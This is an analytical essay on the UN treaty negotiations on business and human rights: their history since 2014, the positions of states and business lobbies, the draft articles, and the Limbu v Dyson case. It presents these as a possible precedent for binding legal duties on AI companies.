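# The UN business and human rights treaty process as a precedent for binding duties on AI companies

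## Voluntary standards, binding law and the decision of 2014

The UN treaty on business and human rights is a proposed international agreement that would make companies legally accountable when their activities harm people's rights. In June 2014, the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, set up an open-ended intergovernmental working group (OEIGWG) to negotiate the treaty. States have negotiated in the group in Geneva since 2015. It held its twelfth session in October 2026 and still has not adopted a text.

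Governments can ask a powerful company that works in many countries to follow voluntary standards, or they can bind it through international law. This choice underlies the UN negotiation, and human rights lawyers have argued over it for about fifty years. It has now come up for artificial intelligence too. An AI company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in most others, and it writes many of its own safety commitments, so some people have begun to call for a treaty on AI.

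### Whom a treaty binds

Lawyers call rules that create legal obligations hard law, and standards that do not soft law. The distinction is not sharp. A binding rule may be so vague that nobody can tell when a company has broken it, or there may be no court or committee to decide whether it has. Soft law can also lead to hard law, as when states followed the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 with two binding covenants in 1966.

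Treaties normally bind the states that ratify them, and companies cannot ratify treaties. A company has an indirect duty if a treaty obliges states to bind it through their national law, and a direct duty if international law binds the company itself. *The Necessity for a Business and Human Rights Treaty* (Bilchitz 2016) illustrates the difference with the right to fair wages in one of the 1966 covenants. If the duty is indirect, each state must pass and enforce a wage law, and an underpaid worker relies on that law. If it is direct, the employer owes fair wages under the covenant, regardless of what the state has done.

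International human rights law today mostly binds companies indirectly, through states, though international crimes such as genocide are a disputed exception. It therefore relies heavily on the host state, where a company operates or its activity causes harm. That state may be poor, corrupt or afraid of losing the investment. The home state, where the company is based, is allowed to step in, but lawyers disagree about whether it has to.

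### The code, the Norms and the Guiding Principles

Developing countries took the matter to the UN in the early 1970s, as part of a wider push for a fairer world economy. A UN commission began to draft a code of conduct for transnational corporations. Early versions focused more on protecting the economies and sovereignty of poorer states than on individual rights. Developed countries, home to most of the investors, secured a second part on how states should treat foreign companies, including protection against expropriation. The negotiators never settled whether the code would be binding, and the UN gave up on it in 1992. States did, however, write protections similar to those in the second part into binding investment treaties.

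The next attempt came from a panel of experts under the Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor. In 2003 the panel approved draft Norms on the responsibilities of transnational corporations. The Norms were not a treaty, but the drafters worded them as obligations, and they would have required companies themselves to respect, protect and fulfil human rights within their "sphere of influence". Business groups fought the Norms, and the Commission declined to act on them, stating that the draft had no legal status. John Ruggie (2014), in *A UN Business and Human Rights Treaty?*, recalled that few states, North or South, supported the Norms, but Bilchitz describes a split between developed and developing countries.

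Ruggie, a Harvard professor, had a part in this story. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to look at the problem afresh, and he spent six years and nearly fifty consultations on what became the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Council endorsed them in 2011 with every member in agreement. There are 31 principles, in three parts:

- The state duty to protect: states must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through policy, regulation and the courts.
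- The corporate responsibility to respect: companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with the harm they are involved in. The main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for such harm.
- Access to remedy: victims should be able to get redress, in court or by other means.

The state duty restates existing binding law. The corporate responsibility is not legally binding; Ruggie deliberately based it on what society expects of business. He wrote that the project would "never have left the tarmac" if he had tried to create new legal obligations. The Council also created the expert Working Group, whose five independent members promote the Principles and have no part in negotiating the treaty.

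### Resolution 26/9

The consensus lasted a little over two years. In September 2013 Ecuador's delegation called for a legally binding framework, speaking also for the African Group, the Arab Group and several other states. Ecuador had a long dispute over pollution with the oil company Texaco, later part of Chevron. South Africa, which brought the resolution with Ecuador, had a history with companies that had helped sustain apartheid. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Two new Human Rights Council resolutions on business and human rights*, more than 600 non-governmental organisations backed the proposal, though Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch did not join their coalition.

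The Council voted on 26 June 2014. The official text of resolution 26/9, the UN Human Rights Council's *Elaboration of an international legally binding instrument on transnational corporations* (2014), ends with the recorded vote:

| Region | In favour (20) | Against (14) | Abstaining (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa | None | Botswana, Gabon, Sierra Leone |
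| Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Philippines, Viet Nam | Japan, South Korea | Kuwait, Maldives, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Europe | Russia | Austria, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Montenegro, Romania, the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, United Kingdom | None |
| Americas | Cuba, Venezuela | United States | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru |

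Ecuador is missing from the table because it had no seat on the Council that year. The resolution passed with the votes of fewer than half of the 47 members. Seven of the thirteen states that abstained were ones Ecuador had claimed to speak for nine months earlier: Peru, three Gulf monarchies and three African countries. Every EU member on the Council voted no, as did the United States, Japan and South Korea, so the new process began without the support of the home states of most of the world's large multinationals.

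The Council told the working group to draw up a legally binding instrument that would use international human rights law to regulate the activities of "transnational corporations and other business enterprises". A footnote in the mandate excludes purely local businesses, which started a dispute that continues. The working group was to spend its first two sessions discussing content, scope, nature and form, and the chair was to bring draft elements to the third. The Council set no deadline and did not choose between direct and indirect duties for companies. To "regulate" them could mean either, and the preamble puts the primary responsibility for human rights on states while giving companies a "responsibility to respect" those rights, a phrase from the Guiding Principles.

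*Human Rights Council* (2014), a UN press summary reposted by Vietnam Human Rights Defenders, records the delegates' reasons. Ecuador's delegate said that companies enjoyed protection while their victims had only voluntary norms. India's delegate agreed that the Guiding Principles could not give victims a remedy. The US delegate objected that a "one size fits all" instrument did not suit such a diverse field and would threaten the Principles, and the British delegate saw the issue as a matter of national rule of law. Ireland's delegate worried that a working group of governments lacked the technical skill to deal with remedies, and said that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, would do it better. China voted yes, but its delegate called the matter complex and asked for in-depth study first.

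After the vote, the United States and the EU warned that they would not cooperate with the working group, as Global Issues reported in *After Losing Vote, U.S.-EU Threaten to Undermine Treaty* (2014). The next day the Council committed itself to soft law as well as hard law by adopting another resolution, led by Norway, this time by consensus. The resolution extended the expert Working Group's mandate by three years, according to UN Geneva (2014), and started consultations on legal options for improving victims' access to remedy.

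### Is one treaty too blunt a tool?

Ruggie had set out his objection in January 2014, five months before the vote. He argued that business and human rights is not a single subject because it cuts across labour law, anti-discrimination law, trade and investment law, consumer protection, company law and other fields, and that states have conflicting interests in all of them. In his view, a treaty covering the whole field would need wording so general that it could hardly support a legal claim.

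He also made a point about enforcement that is harder to answer. If a treaty places duties directly on companies, someone has to enforce them, and few observers expected an international court for corporations. States could do it, but most already have a treaty obligation to protect people on their own territory from companies. A new treaty therefore adds something only if home states also police what their companies do abroad, and governments had shown by their conduct that they would not accept this for the full range of rights.

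Ruggie wanted treaties that were "precision tools", starting with business involvement in gross abuses such as genocide, extrajudicial killing and slavery. Soon after the vote, in *The Past as Prologue?* (2014), he also criticised the treaty's opponents. He asked why companies rely on some 3,000 investment treaties and trade-agreement chapters to take states to international arbitration if national law and courts are good enough. Other scholars, including Jolyon Ford in *The risk of regulatory ritualism*, shared his doubts about a comprehensive treaty. Ford thought the arguments for one reflected a field that was under-theorised in many important respects.

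Bilchitz replied that breadth is a reason to have a treaty. The existing human rights covenants also set out broad rights, and expert committees interpret them in published comments and country reviews. His idea was close to a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols or national law. He also noted that critics could make the same complaint about the Guiding Principles, which cover every right and every company.

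That last point is only partly fair, since guidance can be vague in a way that a liability rule cannot. But later events have weakened the claim about abstraction. France, Germany and Norway have since made due diligence a legal duty for larger companies, which suggests that a duty to follow a process can be broad and still definite enough to enforce, whether it changes results or mainly produces paperwork. And when the U.S. government (2020) attacked the draft treaty, it repeated the "one-size-fits-all" complaint but also called the text heavy-handed and prescriptive, which a treaty with too little in it would not be. Its objection that the draft attached criminal liability to an undefined range of abuses does come close to Ruggie's worry.

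### Do victims need binding law?

The case for a treaty is strongest on remedy. Bilchitz's main example is Ogoniland in Nigeria, where oil companies had badly polluted the land. In 2001 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Nigeria had failed to protect the people living there. It made no finding against the companies and could not award compensation, so the victims had to depend on the government that had failed them. Some victims of corporate abuse elsewhere had been able to sue in the United States under an old statute, until the Supreme Court narrowed that route in 2013. After a first draft of the treaty appeared, the Transnational Institute made a similar case in *A response to Professor John Ruggie's 'Comments on the “Zero Draft” Treaty'*, calling the treaty a historic chance to create a remedy system that works across borders.

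The evidence on the voluntary standards mostly supports this side. Ruggie himself admitted in January 2014 that nobody had systematically assessed what the Guiding Principles had achieved. A 2020 report for the European Commission concluded that companies' actual due diligence under soft law had been very poor. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies, found in 2022 that most of those it tracked had improved, though slowly.

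It is less clear that victims need *direct* duties, because a treaty can require states to bind companies through national law. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, states promise to make bribery a crime. Someone who pays a bribe then breaks national law, even though the convention itself does not bind that person. Bilchitz suggests this convention as a possible model, but he also argues that if international law requires states to make companies respect rights, companies must already owe that respect, or states would have nothing to enforce. The convention shows that this does not follow. Sometimes victims do not even need a treaty. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from a subsidiary's copper mine, on ordinary principles of negligence.

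Victims in such cases need a court with power over the parent company, and rules that stop the parent from using its subsidiaries to avoid liability. Bilchitz's better argument here is about collective action. A country that opens its courts to foreign victims may lose investment to countries that keep theirs closed, so few will do it alone, but a treaty would let them do it together. Indirect duties would be enough for that. Direct duties would matter most where no state is willing to act, but then someone else would have to enforce them, which again raises Ruggie's question about the missing court.

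Bilchitz also rejected the narrower treaty on gross abuses because it would probably leave out most violations of economic and social rights, as well as disasters such as the Rana Plaza collapse of 2013, which killed some 1,200 people in a building of garment factories in Bangladesh. The objection is strong, but it has less force if the narrow treaty is only a first step.

In July 2014 Ruggie predicted that if the sponsors held to the terms of their resolution, either the talks would drag on for a decade or more and end like the code of conduct, or developing countries would adopt a treaty that the home states of most multinationals would not ratify. Bilchitz called this kind of reasoning conservative and pointed out that the International Criminal Court and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had also begun in deep disagreement. Twelve years on, the Business and Human Rights Resource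 Centre is still following the working group's sessions on its *UN binding treaty* page, so Ruggie was right about the delay. He was not necessarily right about its cause, since the states that shared his doubts also said from the start that they would stay away. And because the Council chose the broad mandate, nobody knows whether his narrow treaty would have gone any faster.

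## How the negotiation works and why it has taken twelve years

The working group holds one five-day formal session a year, so its twelve sessions since 2015 add up to about sixty scheduled days. Opening statements used up part of that time, and the first two sessions took place before anybody had written a text. The timetable explains some of the delay, apart from any disagreement. But governments can add days if they want a treaty badly enough, and for most of the period they did not.

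### One year of talks

Ecuador has chaired the group from the start, and its ambassador in Geneva, Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, chaired the 2024 and 2025 sessions. Each year of talks now begins with his roadmap, which groups the draft's articles and sets dates for consultations on them. About two weeks before each consultation, he circulates a "non-paper", an informal document with no legal status that he prepares with a panel of legal experts. Participants discuss it on the first day, and on the second he may suggest wording to bridge their differences. Nobody can settle the text at these consultations, because formal negotiation happens only in the yearly session.

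That session usually falls in October, and any UN member state may take part. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report on the tenth session of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2024) describes the routine. The chair presents an article, and states propose wording or respond to each other's proposals, which appear on a screen labelled with the proposing state's name. International organisations, national human rights institutions and non-governmental organisations speak next, before states speak again. The legal experts answer questions that the chair has selected from states' suggestions. On the last day the chair makes recommendations, the group adopts a report to the Human Rights Council, and the cycle starts again with the next roadmap.

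This routine makes it easier to collect proposals than to choose between them. States' amendments go into a compilation, which becomes the starting point for the following year. A single reading of the July 2023 draft took three sessions. In December 2024 the group ran out of time after covering only Articles 4 to 11, so it left Articles 12 to 24 until October 2025.

| Year | Text | Companies covered, or status |
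|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Elements for a draft | Outline for the third session |
| 2018 | Zero draft and draft optional protocol | Focus on transnational business |
| 2019 | Revised draft | All businesses |
| 2020 | Second revised draft | All businesses |
| 2021 | Third revised draft | All businesses, with emphasis on transnational activities |
| 2023 | Updated draft | Same approach; still the basis for negotiation in the 2025 session |
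| 2025 | Chair's suggested redrafting of Articles 4 to 11 | Thirteen suggestions without legal status |
| 2026 | Informal papers on Articles 1 to 3 and 12 to 24 | No legal status |

The 2025 redraft shows how little time states have to resolve disagreements. In it, after months of consultations, the chair tried to find wording that most states could accept. It reached participants on 14 October, six days before the session opened, according to an observer's account posted by Backer (2025), *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session of the open-ended intergovernmental working*. States made only general comments and asked for more time, and the chair gave them until February 2026 to reply in writing.

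### Decision 56/116 and the missing money

In July 2024 the Human Rights Council tried to speed up the negotiations with decision 56/116. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the decision strengthened support for the working group and provided for funded consultations between sessions. The chair also recruited the legal experts that year. In 2026 three consultations added six days to the five participants would otherwise have had on the treaty. The Council adopted the decision by consensus, ten years after the split vote that created the group. Even governments that disliked the treaty accepted more support for the talks, though this commits them to much less than signing it would.

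The promised money soon fell short. By December 2024 a UN budget advisory committee had recommended cuts, and the chief financial officer of the UN human rights office warned delegates that it might receive only a fraction of what the decision required. The organisers cancelled a fourth consultation planned for 2025 for lack of funds, according to *Transnational corporations treaty must prioritise people and planet over corporate interests* by ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders. ISHR also complained that the organisers had dropped remote participation and video messages, which made it harder for people who could not travel to take part. Building work at the Palais des Nations then forced the October session into a smaller room, and some people who wanted to attend could not.

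Most of these obstacles are recent, so they cannot explain the first nine years, when the talks were normally scheduled for one week a year.

### Which companies?

The longest-running dispute is over which companies the treaty should cover. The footnote to resolution 26/9 defines "other business enterprises" as "all business enterprises that have a transnational character in their operational activities" and excludes "local businesses registered in terms of relevant domestic law". On a strict reading, the treaty would cover a foreign-owned mine but not a locally owned mine next door that sells only domestically, even if both poisoned the same river.

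Supporters of the footnote reply that the two mines are in different legal positions. The local owner is subject to the courts of the country where the harm happened, but a multinational can move assets and liability across borders. They also want to spare small firms in developing countries. But a wider treaty would protect people regardless of who owned the company and would not put foreign investors at a disadvantage. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), the largest business federation in the talks, adds that governments could use a narrow definition to exempt their own state-owned enterprises.

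*The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (Uribe Terán, March 2026) lists the African Group and the G77, a coalition of developing countries, as wanting the treaty to focus on transnational companies, and the EU and the United States as wanting it to cover all businesses. But at a consultation in May 2026, Palestine, Colombia and Mexico, all strong supporters of a treaty, also wanted it to cover all business activities, according to *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (Franciscans International, 2026).

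In the 2019 and 2020 drafts, the chair extended the treaty to all businesses, partly to bring in the EU and others. The EU still did not begin formal negotiations, and in 2020 the United States restated its opposition to the whole process, which suggests that scope was not the main obstacle for developed countries. The change also annoyed some of the treaty's supporters, and the 2021 draft partly reversed it.

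The dispute may now be easing. The chair's 2026 paper on scope bases it on a company's activities rather than its structure, so negotiators would not have to define a transnational corporation and a company could not avoid the treaty by restructuring. In *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making*, Celia Sudhoff of the Global Policy Forum reported that this approach brought states noticeably closer together in April. She also acknowledged that the short discussion could reflect a lack of interest as easily as a willingness to compromise. Someone would still have to decide which activities are transnational, the problem the IOE has raised for years.

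### Governments in the room and governments that negotiate

The EU has no negotiating mandate because its member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, have not authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the Union. In October 2025 the EU delegation commented on nearly every article under discussion and then repeated that it had no formal mandate, according to *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, an account by CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations. The EU can therefore influence the wording without committing itself to the result. France and Portugal have helped the chair look for compromises, but only in their national capacities.

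The United States has opposed the process more openly than China, which voted for it in 2014. Because both countries attended the talks in December 2024, China's attendance is little indication of whether it would ratify a treaty.

The African Group helped start the process and supports making parent companies answer in the courts of their home states. But only 17 of Africa's 54 countries were among the 74 UN members on that session's attendance list, compared with 20 of the EU's 27. This may reflect a shortage of negotiators rather than weak support for a treaty. Small missions in Geneva have many meetings to cover, and the observer whose account Backer posted thought that some states needed help from non-governmental organisations to take part.

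Resistance also comes from outside the rich Western countries. In 2025 Gulf states repeatedly opposed references to sexual orientation and gender identity, and several delegations challenged a provision on corporate influence over policymaking. At the May 2026 consultation, Franciscans International counted Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia among the states arguing for more restrictive wording.

The explanation for the delay that best fits the record is the home states' reluctance, but reluctance alone does not fully explain it. A majority of willing states could have tried to finish a treaty without them, just as 20 votes were enough to start the process. The chair has instead sought consensus. A likely reason is that a treaty meant to open home states' courts does much less if those states stay out. If so, the delay is partly a choice by the treaty's supporters, who would rather wait than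 end up with the treaty Ruggie predicted, which the home states would not ratify.

### What business lobbying can explain

Business takes part through federations, most consistently the IOE, the International Chamber of Commerce and the United States Council for International Business. The CHREN Human Rights Clinic's *Corporations in the UN Business and Human Rights Treaty Negotiations* (2025), a study from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, traced their positions session by session. All three support the Guiding Principles and oppose binding international duties on companies. They argue that such duties would let governments hand their responsibilities to the private sector, and that legal uncertainty and compliance costs could discourage investment in developing countries. The IOE also warns of frivolous lawsuits by victims' groups.

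Campaigners regard the federations' presence as a conflict of interest. Friends of the Earth Europe accused corporate lobby groups of threatening states in the Global South and attacking the chair in 2025. During the October 2026 session, Friends of the Earth International complained in *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* that corporate lobbyists were entering the talks as "non-governmental organisations". The UN's list did classify the IOE and the American council that way in 2024.

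The federations' influence is harder to establish. They can speak and submit wording, but only states negotiate. Their demands overlap heavily with what the United States and the EU wanted anyway, so business may not have caused the changes that pleased it. In 2021 the IOE complained that the latest draft contained "minor to no changes" in response to its concerns. Private lobbying in capitals may well have mattered more than speeches in Geneva. The clinic recommended that states disclose such contacts, which would make the federations' influence easier to assess.

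The clinic also found a mismatch between the federations and some large companies. More than 100 companies and business networks publicly backed the EU's due diligence directive in April 2024, and Nestlé, Mars and Ferrero were among those that objected when the Commission planned to reopen it. The researchers found no public statement on the UN treaty from any individual company, and no sign that the IOE's secretariat had consulted its members thoroughly before speaking for them. The federations oppose the treaty, but nobody has shown that companies in general do.

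### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The 11th session, from 20 to 24 October 2025, was more productive than most. States finished their first complete reading of the updated draft and began to discuss the chair's thirteen suggestions. According to CIDSE, 63 states took part. This was eleven fewer than in the previous year's list, though CIDSE saw the turnout as a sign of growing ownership of the process. ESCR-Net (2026), a network of human rights groups, reported that the chair had announced his intention to finalise the treaty within two years. It listed scope, liability, jurisdiction and protection against corporate influence as unresolved, and these issues account for much of the controversy over the treaty.

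The 12th session ran from 12 to 16 October 2026. The organisers changed the dates in July, so some announcements still give the original 19 to 23 October, and one from CIDSE gives 16 to 22 October. *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a press release by the Austrian groups Südwind and NeSoVe, confirms that the session opened on 12 October. In it, the groups demand that Austria end its silence and take an active part.

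States again ended the week without a treaty. They unanimously approved the chair's plan for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027, according to Rusca (2026), in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*. Cuba and Palestine supported a campaign proposal for an international court to try transnational companies, and the campaign says other delegations showed interest. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, also reported that the idea was gaining support in Geneva. Rusca added that governments had not agreed to create the court. The outcome described here relies on her account, because a brief search in early December 2026 found no official report of the session, published 2027 roadmap or new draft.

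The chair's two-year target now looks very tight. If he keeps to it, states will have one scheduled session to negotiate and finish a text that did not exist when they approved the plan. Their first reading of the last draft took three sessions. They may get more time, because Sudhoff reported that the organisers could use the extra days under decision 56/116 to lengthen the 2027 session instead of holding separate consultations.

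Many of the treaty's strongest supporters do not want the negotiations rushed. In a joint statement published in Franciscans International's *Third intersessional meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group on transnational corporations* (2026), four civil society coalitions told the chair in May that the strength of the text mattered more than "arbitrary deadlines". They also wanted any draft for the October 2027 session released by June to allow time to study it. Just before the 12th session, CIDSE also asked for substance over speed.

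Their fear is reasonable, because a weak treaty could repeat the Guiding Principles in legal language and leave victims no better off, while governments claimed that the problem was solved. But waiting leaves victims without a new remedy in the meantime, and there is no guarantee that governments will be more willing in 2030 than they are now. The coalitions also said that the search for broad support must not come at the expense of substance. But if victims need the courts of states that stay outside the treaty, some of that substance depends on those states' support.

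### Laws made in the meantime

National and regional lawmakers have moved much faster. The French parliament took about two years to pass the duty of vigilance law of 2017. It applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations, at their subsidiaries and at suppliers with which they have an established relationship. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can claim damages if its failure to comply caused their loss. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines because the law defined the offence too vaguely. This was close to Ruggie's objection to a broad treaty, but the Council left the duty in place.

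The EU followed with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the Commission proposed in February 2022 and the EU adopted in May 2024. It required EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, including in their supply chains. In February 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commission proposed simplifying the directive in a package called Omnibus I. A political agreement late that year raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Uribe Terán estimates that this exempted about 70 per cent of companies, presumably meaning those originally covered. He adds that the changes removed or weakened the civil liability provisions, which had offered victims their main route into European courts.

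The French and EU laws show that the subject is not too complicated to legislate on. A parliament can decide by majority, and EU governments did not need the agreement of China or the United States. The directive also shows how quickly a legislature can narrow a law it has passed. Uribe Terán concludes that a treaty is needed as a stable minimum, and no government or parliament can rewrite a treaty on its own. But the governments that narrowed the directive are among those whose support the treaty needs. In October 2025 the EU delegation raised the changes to the directive in its general statement to the working group. The EU has little reason to accept stricter due diligence rules in Geneva while it is cutting back its own.

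## What the draft treaty would require and how it would reach a company

The draft of July 2023 has 24 articles. Nearly all the duties in them fall on states, so they reach companies only through national law. If a state ratifies the treaty but its parliament never passes such a law, a victim will usually have no legal basis for suing the company, because only the state has broken the treaty.

The United Nations' *Updated draft legally binding instrument to regulate, in international human rights law* contains the 2023 articles and the changes states proposed in 2023 and 2024. Backer reproduced the chair's October 2025 suggestions for Articles 4 to 11.

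### From duties on companies to duties on states

The chair's 2017 outline went further than the current draft. It listed obligations for companies as well as states, and raised the idea of an international court to judge companies. The 2018 zero draft placed its main duties on states instead, and later drafts have done the same. Like resolution 26/9, the 2023 preamble puts the main duty on states and gives companies only a "responsibility to respect" human rights.

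Some states want to restore direct duties on companies. Cameroon, Colombia and Ghana proposed a preamble paragraph under which companies have obligations in international human rights law, independent of home-state and host-state law. Cuba, Egypt and others would change "responsibility" to "obligation", which Panama and Peru oppose. A preamble can guide how judges interpret a treaty, but it does not create enforceable duties. Ghana also proposed a clause in Article 6 under which companies "shall be bound by their obligations under this Treaty". The clause would add little unless states also rewrote the other articles, which give companies hardly any obligations.

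### Prevention (Article 6)

Article 6 would require each state to regulate the businesses in its territory or jurisdiction, or otherwise under its control, and to make human rights due diligence a legal requirement. A company would have to check whether its preventive measures work, tell affected people what it is doing, publish impact assessments before and during its operations, and consult people who might be affected. States could adjust these requirements to a company's size, sector and level of risk.

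Companies must also take steps to prevent abuse by third parties that they control, manage or supervise. That description fits a subsidiary better than an independent supplier, whose biggest customer may dictate the price and the deadline without managing the factory. States need to make such prevention a legal duty only "in appropriate cases", and the draft lets them decide which cases those are.

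The United States proposed replacing "shall" with "should" in much of the article, which would make those duties recommendations. Morocco and Panama wanted states to act progressively and within their existing resources. The chair advised against both changes, arguing that states' duty to regulate business usually takes effect immediately. His version adds environmental protection to due diligence and covers what companies do at home and abroad. Saudi Arabia proposed a much shorter due diligence paragraph that included good-faith consultation but not impact assessments.

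A company can follow every step of a due diligence process and still cause harm. Whether it must then pay depends on Article 8.

### Liability and remedy (Articles 7 and 8)

Article 8 requires a "comprehensive and adequate" system of liability for abuses that arise from a company's activities or business relationships. Each state can choose criminal, civil or administrative liability to suit its own legal principles. Victims could hold a company liable without first proving that an individual manager was liable.

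The more specific part of the article is oddly narrow. States must make companies liable for conspiring to commit an abuse, and for aiding, abetting, facilitating or counselling one. These terms come from criminal law and fit a company that helps a militia better than they fit a buyer that ignores conditions at a supplier. The 2021 draft also covered a company's failure to prevent abuse by certain business partners, and stated that due diligence would not automatically protect the company from liability. The 2023 draft left out both provisions. Global Campaign (2024), an analysis by a coalition of social movements, traced Articles 6 to 9 almost word for word to informal proposals by the chair. France's national human rights commission, CNCDH (2023), welcomed improvements in terminology but warned of "major setbacks" and asked for better definitions of due diligence and liability.

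The chair's 2025 suggestions would fix some of this. Companies would be liable for causing or contributing to an abuse, including by failing to act. They would also share liability if they did not take adequate measures to prevent foreseeable abuse by a business partner, and the victim could claim the full amount from any of the liable companies. Palestine, Ghana and South Africa had gone further, asking for shared liability for every company involved, anywhere in the value chain, and for the return of the rule that due diligence is no automatic defence.

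The chair's version of shared liability is easier to defend because it would not make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen. But without the rule on due diligence, a court might accept a well-written audit as an "adequate measure" and leave the victim without a remedy.

Under Article 7, states must help victims get into court and have a fair chance there. They must reduce the cost of claims, for instance through financial assistance, lower court fees or protection from paying the company's legal costs if the victim loses. They must provide for group actions and fair disclosure of evidence. Where appropriate, they must make evidence easier to produce, for example by reversing the burden of proof so that the company has to disprove the claim.

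Palestine would make the reversal compulsory. Colombia, Mexico and Panama would delete a related paragraph in Article 8, though Article 7 would still mention the idea. The chair cautioned that compulsory disclosure could conflict with due process and the presumption of innocence. That objection is serious in a criminal trial but much weaker in a civil claim for damages.

Many of these duties apply only so far as they are consistent with a state's existing legal system. A government that offers victims little help today could therefore cite its current law to justify continuing to do so. Sudhoff reported that the chair's legal experts criticised these references to existing law in 2026, arguing that the treaty should raise standards rather than preserve the current patchwork of national laws.

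### Courts, time limits and choice of law (Articles 9 to 11)

Under Article 9, a state would have to give its courts jurisdiction if the abuse or the harm happened there, if the company is domiciled there, or if a victim bringing a civil claim is a national or resident. A company counts as domiciled wherever it is incorporated, has its main assets or operations, has its central management, or does most of its business. Saudi Arabia wants to remove the victim's nationality or residence as a ground for jurisdiction.

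Judges in some countries, mainly those with a common-law tradition, can decline a case because a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it. Companies have used this doctrine, called *forum non conveniens*, to send victims back to the host state. The 2023 draft allows it as long as the decision respects victims' rights. Egypt, Palestine and South Africa would block it unless the other court is likely to provide a timely, fair and impartial remedy. The chair instead suggested letting victims who have no other court available sue in a state with a sufficient connection to the case, such as one where the company has assets.

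Article 10 removes time limits for the gravest international crimes. For other abuses, the limit must suit the gravity of the case and allow people time to discover the harm, which matters for illnesses caused by pollution. But the article sets no minimum number of years, so states could choose very different limits.

Article 11 lets victims ask the court to apply the law of another state, which can be the state where the company acted, where the harm was felt, or where the company is domiciled. Russia wants to delete the whole article. The chair acknowledged that the wording leaves unclear whether victims can choose the law or only request it. His suggestion makes the request subject to the legal principles of the court's own state, so it seems victims could only request it.

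### Cooperation, investment agreements and oversight (Articles 12, 14 and 15)

A trial may take place in one country while the documents are in another. Article 12 requires states to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance", including help with evidence requests from private parties in civil cases. ESCR-Net's *Article 12* (2025) objected that states would keep too much discretion to refuse, and criticised attempts to make information-sharing optional.

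The article also contains no duty to enforce another state's judgments, which may be the most serious gap in the text. Earlier drafts had addressed enforcement. In Ecuador's own dispute with Chevron, an Ecuadorian court ordered the company to pay billions of dollars, but Chevron had no significant assets there. A US judge later found that the claimants' side had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. A treaty would need an exception for judgments obtained by fraud, but without any enforcement rule, a judgment obtained honestly could be just as hard to collect.

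Investment agreements may let a foreign company claim compensation when a state tightens its rules. Article 14 requires states to interpret and implement existing trade and investment agreements so that they can still meet their duties under the treaty. Interpretation can settle an ambiguity but cannot remove a right that an agreement clearly gives an investor. The article also does not require future agreements to comply with the treaty. Palestine wanted the preamble to affirm that human rights obligations come first, but Panama would not support this.

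Article 15 would set up a committee of 12 experts, rising to 18 as more states join. Governments would report to it after one year and then every four years, and it would publish recommendations and general comments. It could not hear a victim's complaint or order a company to do anything. The article also provides for a fund for victims' legal and financial aid and a regular conference of member states, which would have to decide how the fund operates. Under Article 18, a state could take another to the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted this in advance, so a government that ratified the treaty and then ignored it might face little more than criticism.

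### Limbu v Dyson

The lawsuit *Limbu v Dyson Technology* shows how much of this would matter in practice. Twenty-four migrant workers sued Dyson group companies in the English courts, alleging forced labour and abusive conditions, including torture, at supplier factories in Malaysia. Dyson denied liability and argued that the case belonged in Malaysia.

The High Court agreed with Dyson in 2023 and halted the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2024. According to Sudhoff, a key factor was that Dyson's decision-making, control mechanisms and relevant documents were in England. The court also found that the workers would have faced major practical obstacles in Malaysia. The ruling settled where the case could be heard, but not whether the allegations were true. In spring 2026 Sudhoff wrote that the dispute over jurisdiction alone had been very costly and that the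 workers had not yet received any compensation.

| Problem for the workers | 2023 draft | Chair's 2025 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A judge may send the case to Malaysia | Still possible, with respect for victims' rights | Still possible, but adds a court of last resort |
| Another company ran the factories | Duty to prevent abuse if Dyson controlled, managed or supervised that company | Liability for failing to prevent foreseeable abuse by a business partner |
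| Dyson holds the documents | Disclosure and, where appropriate, a reversed burden of proof | Much the same |
| Suing is expensive | Financial help, lower fees or protection from the other side's costs | Adds a duty to remove obstacles, not just reduce them |

The draft would change less about jurisdiction than its supporters might hope. English courts already had the power to hear claims against companies based in England, and the dispute in the workers' case was over whether they should use it. Even the stricter wording from Egypt, Palestine and South Africa might not have prevented that dispute, because the High Court thought the workers could get justice in Malaysia.

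The chair's liability rule would help the workers more. They could argue directly that Dyson should have foreseen the abuse and done more to stop it, without having to establish a duty of care under general negligence law. They might also need Article 11 so that the English court could apply an English law implementing the treaty to harm suffered in Malaysia. This assumes that the United Kingdom ratifies the treaty and passes such a law, but it has recorded reservations about central paragraphs of Articles 6 and 8.

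### A hypothetical case: a biased credit score

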